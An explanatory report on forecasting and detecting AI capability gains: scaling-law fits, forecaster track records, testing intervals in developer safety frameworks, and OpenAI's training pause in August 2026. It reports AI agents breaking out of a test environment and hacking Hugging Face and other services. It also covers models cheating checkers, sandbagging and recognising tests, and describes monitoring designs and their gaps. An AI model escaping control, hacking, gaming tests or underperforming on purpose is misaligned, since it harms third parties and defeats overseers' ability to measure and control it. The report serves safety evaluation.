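loss = a × C⁻ᵇ + c

C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The numbers a and b set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls.

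Suppose three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and have losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. The developer is planning a run of 1,000,000 units. If loss cannot fall below a floor of 0.50, the three losses are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 above it, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces that excess by a fifth. Four more tenfold increases would reduce it to 0.64 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.26. Adding back the floor gives a forecast loss of 0.76.

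But the developer has to estimate the floor from the same three measurements, and a curve with no floor fits them almost as well:

| Compute | Measured loss | Curve with a floor of 0.50 | Curve with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | not yet trained | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The curves are within 0.01 of each other for the small models and 0.10 apart for the large one. A test run of 10,000 units, 1% of the planned compute, would help designers choose between them, because the curves predict losses of 0.91 and 0.86 at that scale.

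### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of what training will produce. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. It used no partial results from GPT-4 itself. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

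The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve described the logarithm of the pass rate:

−average log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

Suppose k is 0.2 and the left-hand side is 2.0 for a small model, which means a typical pass rate of 14%. A thousand times as much compute divides the left-hand side by about 4, to 0.5, which means a typical pass rate of 61%.

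This method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, so the method gave no forecasts for the problems where success would have looked most like a new ability. OpenAI sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

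OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI planned to record forecasts for more abilities before future training runs and hoped that other developers would do the same. If they do, they publish few of their forecasts, so the public record is small and may over-represent the successful ones.

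### Fitted curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because a pass rate can't exceed 100% and often levels off well below that. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to runs in which models practised mathematics problems:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is its ceiling and C is the compute used so far. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 65%, M is 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and B is 2. The pass rate is then 33% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 4,000, 57% after 8,000, 63% after 16,000 and 64% after 32,000. The first two doublings of compute add 12 points each, and the last adds less than 2.

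The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. The researchers fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same part of the run predicted a ceiling of 100%. Fitting the curve to the entire run put the ceiling at 65.5%, a difference within the 2-point margin of error that the researchers had estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. They also extended a fit for a larger model from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the results again followed the curve.

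These extrapolations cover increases in compute by factors of 2 and 2.8, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. They may also cover a part of the run that is easy to predict. At the fitted steepness of 1.7, doubling the compute late in a run removes about 70% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. If the model was 3 points below its ceiling halfway through, the second half added only about 2 points, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. The more useful finding is that fitting an S-shaped curve to half the run located the ceiling, while fitting a power law did not.

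Small changes in method can move the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, so a curve fitted before that change would have put the ceiling 9 points too low. The curve also can't predict a breakdown. The team's original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran over the length limit. Other methods led with small amounts of compute but fell behind with more. In both cases, a developer who trusted the early results would have overestimated the model's later performance.

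The forecasts also apply only to problems from the same collection as the practice problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on these problems kept rising while performance on other tests stalled, so a developer watching only the pass rate would have missed the stall.

Khatri and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they filled a batch with more problems or more attempts per problem, but suspected that this might change with much larger batches. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to allocate compute to attempts.

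### Why test scores are harder to predict

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but that isn't the only reason test scores are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified another in multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Here is an invented case:

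| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | Correct |
| Medium | 4% | 5% | Wrong |
| Large | 8% | 6% | Correct |

The percentages are low because the model could also have continued with text that isn't one of the options. The probability of the right answer doubles each time, which would be easy to forecast, but to forecast the result, the developer would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes.

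The researchers measured this effect with five families of models and twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the wrong options, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and a scoring rule that gives partial credit did little to restore it.

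These figures are for individual questions, and an average over many questions is easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that found clearer trends after combining dozens of tests. An average is less useful to a developer who needs to know about one dangerous skill.

Researchers have since looked for laws that cover more kinds of test. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) deals with tests in which the model writes its own answer, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the context a model receives.

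### Looking for an ability before it appears

Designers have no trend to extrapolate when every existing model scores no better than guessing on a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues got an earlier signal by fine-tuning weak models on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than a model that is only given a few examples in its prompt, and with more fine-tuning data it starts to succeed at an even higher loss.

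The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and followed it back to the case without fine-tuning:

loss at which success begins = k × (log D)ᵅ + c

Suppose models fine-tuned on 6,400, 1,600 and 400 examples begin to succeed at losses of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. Each time the data shrinks by a factor of four, the model needs a loss 0.1 lower. If this trend holds for three more steps, a model given about six examples, few enough to fit in a prompt, would need a loss of 1.7. The developer can then use an ordinary scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach that loss.

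Snell and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the correct loss. The method gave the earliest warning on a broad exam and on arithmetic word problems, where it still worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for success. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half.

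An error of 0.1 in a forecast of the loss is equivalent to four and a half years of change at the pace OpenAI's loss was falling before February 2026, or less than eight months at the faster pace since then. This is only a rough guide to how precise such a forecast would need to be, because losses on different texts aren't directly comparable.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a hard programming test called APPS. The researchers predicted that larger models trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

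The method needs a known task and examples of it, so it can't reveal abilities that nobody is looking for, such as the unknown ones Pachocki expects to emerge at lower losses. It may also work badly for agents, which have to combine many skills in one job.

### The record of outside forecasters

People outside the training teams have mostly forecast test scores and dates. Their best-known failure was on MATH, a set of competition math problems. In 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of them, forecasters didn't expect a score of 52% for several years. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found even that forecast startlingly high and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022, which forecasters had thought very unlikely for that year.

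A year later, Steinhardt did much better. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the next result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU, a broad exam, at the 66th. Both were close to the middle of his range.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a broader check, using a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

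| Measure | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

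The FrontierMath results show how a surprise can improve later forecasts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Extrapolating from earlier scores would have missed that jump, but the survey's median forecast for the end of the year was almost exactly right.

The largest error was on revenue. The figure given to forecasters was several months old, and the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Even if they had known that and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

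The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, which may be partly because the test was flawed. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held scores down, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%.

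Established experts have also tended to predict too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. One of its questions is about the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which come from international programming contests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judges from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It had already found that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

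Although the median forecast was low, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### AI 2027 and forecasts that ran too fast

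The best-documented overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 21 months after publication would take about 32 months.

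The 65% comes from averaging by category. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors prefer the lower figure. The scenario was faster than the authors' median expectation, so the 65% exaggerates how wrong their actual forecasts were.

The errors had different causes. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but that graph contained an error, and they kept pace with the corrected version. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

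AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI would speed up research, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. It explains that it overestimated the effect in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to the level it had assumed for the start of the year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still gives this speed-up more weight than any other measure, while acknowledging that time horizons are easier to measure.

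In 2026, forecasters started to underestimate progress instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of time horizons already seemed clearly too low by early March. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher who had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 now expects faster progress. He had underestimated how much the models' work on very large tasks would improve with better software around them, an error that partly reflects an elicitation gap.

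### Does past surprise mean more surprise?

People remember the times AI surprised forecasters, which weakens the argument that we should expect more surprises because there have been so many. Suppose forecasters make 200 predictions, each with a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten, and the ranges are as reliable as the forecasters claim. About 20 results will still fall outside their ranges, perhaps 10 above and 10 below. Anyone who collects the 10 cases in which AI did unexpectedly well will have an impressive list, even though the forecasters made no systematic mistake.

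A fixed list of questions avoids this. On the five tests in the 2025 survey, two results were very close to the median forecast, two were well above it and one was below. This suggests some tendency to underestimate progress, but a much weaker one than the MATH example alone would suggest. The five results are also not fully independent, because a single new training method can raise scores on all the tests at once.

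Many forecasts also come without a range or a probability, so nobody can say how surprising the result was. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Having 33 hits is about right if its writers gave each prediction an even chance, but they should have had about 55 if they were 80% sure of each. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and the company did. Events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so this is weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement. The MATH result in 2022 is much better evidence of a failure, because the forecasters had stated their ranges and the result was far outside what they considered likely.

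The argument is more convincing for changes of method. A curve shows what happens when a developer does more of the same, but the earlier FrontierMath scores didn't reflect o3's reasoning training. Suppose a major new method arrives every two years on average, at unpredictable times. The chance of at least one arriving is 39% in the next year and 78% in the next three years. A forecast that ignores new methods will then hold for one year more often than not, but usually won't hold for three.

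A long-range forecast can be badly wrong if it misjudges how fast algorithms improve. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of advanced AI. According to the retrospective, she was close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. She based her estimate mainly on progress in an image-recognition task where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

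This is a good reason to use wide ranges, especially for forecasts several years ahead. It is a weaker reason to expect progress to beat the median forecast, because forecasters learn from their mistakes and can overcorrect, as some may have done in their predictions for SWE-bench Verified.

Designers have an advantage over outside forecasters because they know when they will change their training method. They can try the new method on small models and fit a new curve to the results before the main run. If they also record a forecast with a range at that point, they can treat any result outside the range as a warning during training.

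## How to detect unexpectedly fast gains while training is under way

To notice an unexpected gain during training, a developer can record a forecast with a range and compare it with results from checkpoints tested on a fixed schedule. It can use tools and fine-tuning to bring out what each checkpoint can do, then test the checkpoints in environments unlike the ones they trained in. The developer has to record the forecast and decide which results will make it act before it sees any results, because people can easily adjust either one to fit a number they have already seen.

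### Recording a forecast

A good forecast specifies the test, the scoring rule and the tools the model may use, and it gives a range for every checkpoint as well as for the finished model. Early results can reveal a problem even while they stay within their ranges. For example, if the results were independent, the first three would all land in the top fifth of their ranges by chance only once in 125 times (0.2³). They aren't fully independent, because one wrong assumption in the forecast can push all three up, but the developer wants to find that kind of error too.

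In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reviews a forecast she made on 14 January 2026. She expected the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after that model and reached about 12 hours. Steady growth towards her median would have given about 7 hours by then.

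By early March, Cotra had concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the measurement alone didn't prove it wrong, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 7 hours. Her forecast gave an early warning, but the test was too noisy to confirm it.

Designers can compare test results with a recorded forecast to detect a jump in the level of an ability at the next test, or a faster rate of improvement after several tests. This method can't detect an ability that nobody has listed.

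### Choosing how often to test

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two tests is:

growth = 2^(days between tests ÷ days per doubling)

Suppose an ability doubles every 120 days and the developer tests it every 60 days. It can then grow by a factor of 1.41 between tests, so the developer adopts a safety margin of 1.41. If the developer considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous, it will act at 28 hours. In the worst case, one checkpoint scores just under 28 hours and the next one reaches 40.

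Suppose the doubling time shortens to 60 days. A model that tests at just under 28 hours would reach 40 hours after a month and nearly 57 by the next test. The margin would have failed a month before the developer found out.

| Days between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 120 days | Growth if ability doubles every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 60 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 1.68 | 2.83 |
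| 180 | 2.83 | 8.00 |

The time it takes to get results also matters. If staff need 14 days to run and interpret the tests, an ability tested every 60 days can grow 1.53-fold at the slower rate, or 2.35-fold at the faster one, before anyone can act.

Testing every 30 days would restore the margin, but the developer first has to notice that the rate has changed. Suppose each measurement can be off by 20% in either direction. Growth by a factor of 1.41 over one interval could then look like anything from 0.94 to 2.12, and growth by a factor of 2 could look like 1.33 to 3. The developer can't tell the two rates apart for certain until three intervals, or 180 days, have passed. With errors of 10%, two intervals are enough. Choosing the interval for the fastest plausible rate is therefore safer than choosing it for the current one.

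Rates have changed this much before. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. Over 60 days, those rates produce 1.20-fold and 1.46-fold growth. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing power and can no longer expand as quickly.

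A developer could instead schedule tests by pretraining loss, for example whenever its newest base model's loss is 0.01 lower than that of the last one it tested. At the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before February 2026, that would mean a test about every 166 days, compared with about every 23 days at the rate since then. Tests become more frequent when pretraining loss falls faster, but the schedule doesn't respond to gains from reinforcement learning.

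### The intervals in developers' frameworks

Early safety frameworks mostly scheduled tests by increases in effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase and also every three months, to allow for better fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

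These steps leave long gaps late in a training run. Suppose a run lasts 80 days at a constant speed and uses 16 times as much compute as the last model the developer tested. A twofold rule requires tests on days 10, 20, 40 and 80. A fourfold rule requires them only on days 20 and 80, 60 days apart. A sixfold rule requires one on day 30 and none in the remaining 50 days.

Such rules work poorly for reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability with relatively little compute. Effective compute is supposed to account for better methods too, but a developer can't calculate it without first testing how much those methods helped.

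Later frameworks rely less on fixed multiples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing models during development and before deployment, using quick tests that can keep up with frequent releases and occasional deeper tests to check the quick ones. This suits a company that releases models often, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides when a model in development needs testing. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, including those of February and August 2026. In the six months between them, an ability that doubles every 120 days would grow 2.9-fold, and one that doubles every 60 days more than eightfold.

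Outside testers have tried to cover such gaps by forecasting. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated existing trends to estimate an upper limit on the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months. The estimate holds only if those trends continue, so it offers no protection against unexpectedly fast gains. Developers also can't rely on outsiders to measure each new model promptly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a measurement may come some time after a model's release, or not at all.

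The developer could avoid the worst gaps between tests by testing after a set increase in compute or a set number of days, whichever came first, and shortening both intervals whenever a result was near the top of its range. The tests would still detect only the abilities they cover, but the developer could later use the saved checkpoints to work out when other abilities appeared.

### Bringing out what a checkpoint can do

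A test of a bare checkpoint can miss much of what users will be able to do with it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an influential early estimate of this elicitation gap in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better, and having it write several answers and choose the best. To compare the techniques, they estimated how many times as much training compute would have produced the same improvement.

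Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates came from published results on particular tests, so a technique that matches a twentyfold increase on one task may not help at all on another.

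A factor of five is larger than the fourfold step between tests in Anthropic's early policies. If a developer tested a checkpoint without tools and someone added good tools the next day, the effect could be as large as skipping a testing interval.

Those figures describe models that are now years out of date. The clearest recent example is the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. If Astra completed every level both times, it gained those points by using only about a fifth fewer actions. No one has converted this gap into training compute, so it can't be compared directly with the 2023 estimates.

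Better elicitation can also make a score jump when training has added little. Suppose a developer improves its testing tools between two checkpoints, and the score rises from 40 to 58. The developer then runs the older checkpoint with the new tools and gets 55, so only 3 of the 18 points came from training. It should report both parts, since anyone who uses the model with those tools also benefits from the other 15 points.

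A developer can also predict some jumps by fine-tuning each checkpoint, as in the experiments by Snell and colleagues, but only on tasks it has thought of.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

### Testing outside the training environment

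A checkpoint's scores on its practice tasks can rise because it has learned something general, learned the quirks of those tasks, or found a way to cheat. Tests in other environments help distinguish these cases. They also offer the best chance of finding an unexpected ability, particularly if people give the model broad assignments and read what it does instead of only recording a score.

Real work is a good source of such tests. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

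The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. A jump in one kind of work can therefore be easy to miss in an average. If a model succeeds at 40% of tasks in each of ten equally sized categories and then jumps to 80% in one of them, its overall success rate rises by only 4 points.

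Real tasks also change from month to month as staff learn what agents are good at and hand over different work, so a developer that wants to measure the rate of improvement needs a fixed set of tasks as well.

### Deciding beforehand what triggers action

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI has said it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

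A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to confirm a fivefold pace, it would by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so a threshold like this needs an earlier alarm set below it.

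Anthropic's twofold threshold allows for earlier action because the company can act on a forecast. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold under the July 2026 version of its policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

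A developer that treats full automation of research as the danger point can be at risk before reaching it. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially while people were still doing part of it.

The trigger should also specify whether it applies to the central estimate or to the upper end of the uncertainty interval. If a developer had promised to act at a time horizon of 40 hours, Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours would not have triggered anything, but the upper end of its interval, 66 hours, would have. Using the upper end is safer but causes more unnecessary pauses. A developer that hasn't chosen in advance will be tempted to pick whichever lets it continue.

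### Signals inside the model

Test scores can stay flat while an ability is forming, as they did in the grokking experiments, so researchers have looked for measurements of the network itself that change before the scores do.

One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a network's current solution is. Think of the loss as a landscape, with the trained network at the bottom of a valley. The coefficient, λ, describes how much of the surrounding space has almost the same loss:

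volume with loss within ε of the minimum ≈ constant × ε^λ

Halving the permitted increase in loss, ε, leaves a quarter of the volume if λ is 2, but less than a thousandth if λ is 10. A low λ means that many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, which usually indicates a simpler solution. Researchers estimate λ by randomly shifting the parameters around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises.

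*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) applies the local learning coefficient to a language model with about 3 million parameters. Changes in the coefficient divided the model's training into stages, several of which coincided with changes in behaviour, including the formation of induction heads. The researchers identified the stages after training had finished, so their work is better evidence that the coefficient can date a transition than that it can predict one.

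Changes in a network's representations, the patterns of activity that encode its inputs, are another candidate signal. The table compares the public evidence, most of which comes from experiments described earlier.

| Signal | Size of model | Did it move before behaviour changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the rotation mechanism in grokking | One layer | Yes, by thousands of passes through the data |
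| Movement of parameters on sparse parity | Small networks | Yes |
| Local learning coefficient | About 3 million parameters | Not clearly; it marked stages afterwards |
| Similarity of the routes texts take through OLMoE | 7 billion parameters | It changed as the model generalised |
| Formation of induction heads | Up to 13 billion parameters | No, both changed at about the same time |

The two clear warnings came from the smallest and simplest cases, and in the grokking experiment researchers had to understand the finished mechanism before they knew what to measure. This seriously limits the use of such warnings to detect new abilities in frontier models. For now, an unexplained change inside a network justifies running more tests early, but it is a poor reason to stop training.

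### When the tests stop working

A test stops measuring progress once models can do nearly everything in it. METR estimates a model's time horizon from tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its time horizon. If a collection contains only five very long tasks and a model solves four, its true success rate on such tasks could be anything from about 28% to over 99% (at 95% confidence). Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

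The problem remained in June, when METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

In response, METR has made its tests harder. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results from the new tests. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

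In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards open-ended tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

These tests are good for detecting a change because the scores have plenty of room to rise. If a model designed a useful evaluation for the first time, that would be hard to overlook. But expert judges take much longer than a program to score an answer, so it is difficult to test every checkpoint this way.

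Time horizons can also make steady improvement look like a sudden gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon of a steadily improving model would rise quickly between 3 and 30 minutes, and a developer could mistake this for faster learning.

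A model's score depends on how the developer counts tasks the model passed by cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, passes 20 by exploiting the checker and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the cheated passes count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if they are excluded. Counting them as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If cheating becomes more common from one checkpoint to the next, the first score can rise while the second falls. The developer should choose a rule before seeing the results and track the amount of cheating separately.

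False alarms become more likely as a developer adds tests. If it runs 30 tests on a checkpoint, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its range by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the developer repeats any test that raises an alarm and acts only when the second result agrees, the chance falls to about 7%. But it will also miss more real gains, because a gain that sets off a single test 80% of the time will set off both the test and its repeat only 64% of the time.

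METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, giving each up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 proved to be random noise when METR checked them carefully. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The test can detect small improvements because it measures their size rather than pass or fail, but the noise is about as large as improvements on this scale.

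Models can also increasingly recognise when they are in a test, and may then behave differently from how they would in use.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, partly because of test results and partly because its existing safeguards had failed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

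The test results concerned a different model, Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says was not involved in the attack. In early August, a few days of internal tests showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Within days, on 7 August, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level.

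On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to deploy. During the pause, staff strengthened their research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. According to a later post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI started the large run on 28 August and placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September.

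This was a partial stop. The framework calls for a halt when a model reaches Critical and OpenAI hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had decided only that it couldn't rule Critical out, and it let some Astra training and testing continue under stricter controls. This shows why a trigger should explicitly cover cases where a developer can't rule the danger out. Otherwise, the developer may carry on until the danger is certain.

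OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring, which had concentrated on the uses OpenAI thought riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning available to them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

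An alert within half an hour would be much faster than the week or so OpenAI took to connect its agents with the July attack. But the system looks for harmful or unauthorised behaviour, so a model that became twice as good at hacking while following all its instructions might never set it off. Developers still need checkpoint tests to detect growth in ability.

Other companies might respond differently to similar evidence. According to Axios, OpenAI may have been the first leading company to commit to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but weakened that pledge in February 2026.

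### The proposal for common limits

In his essay on pretraining loss, Pachocki proposes that developers agree to stop at a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model through its written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

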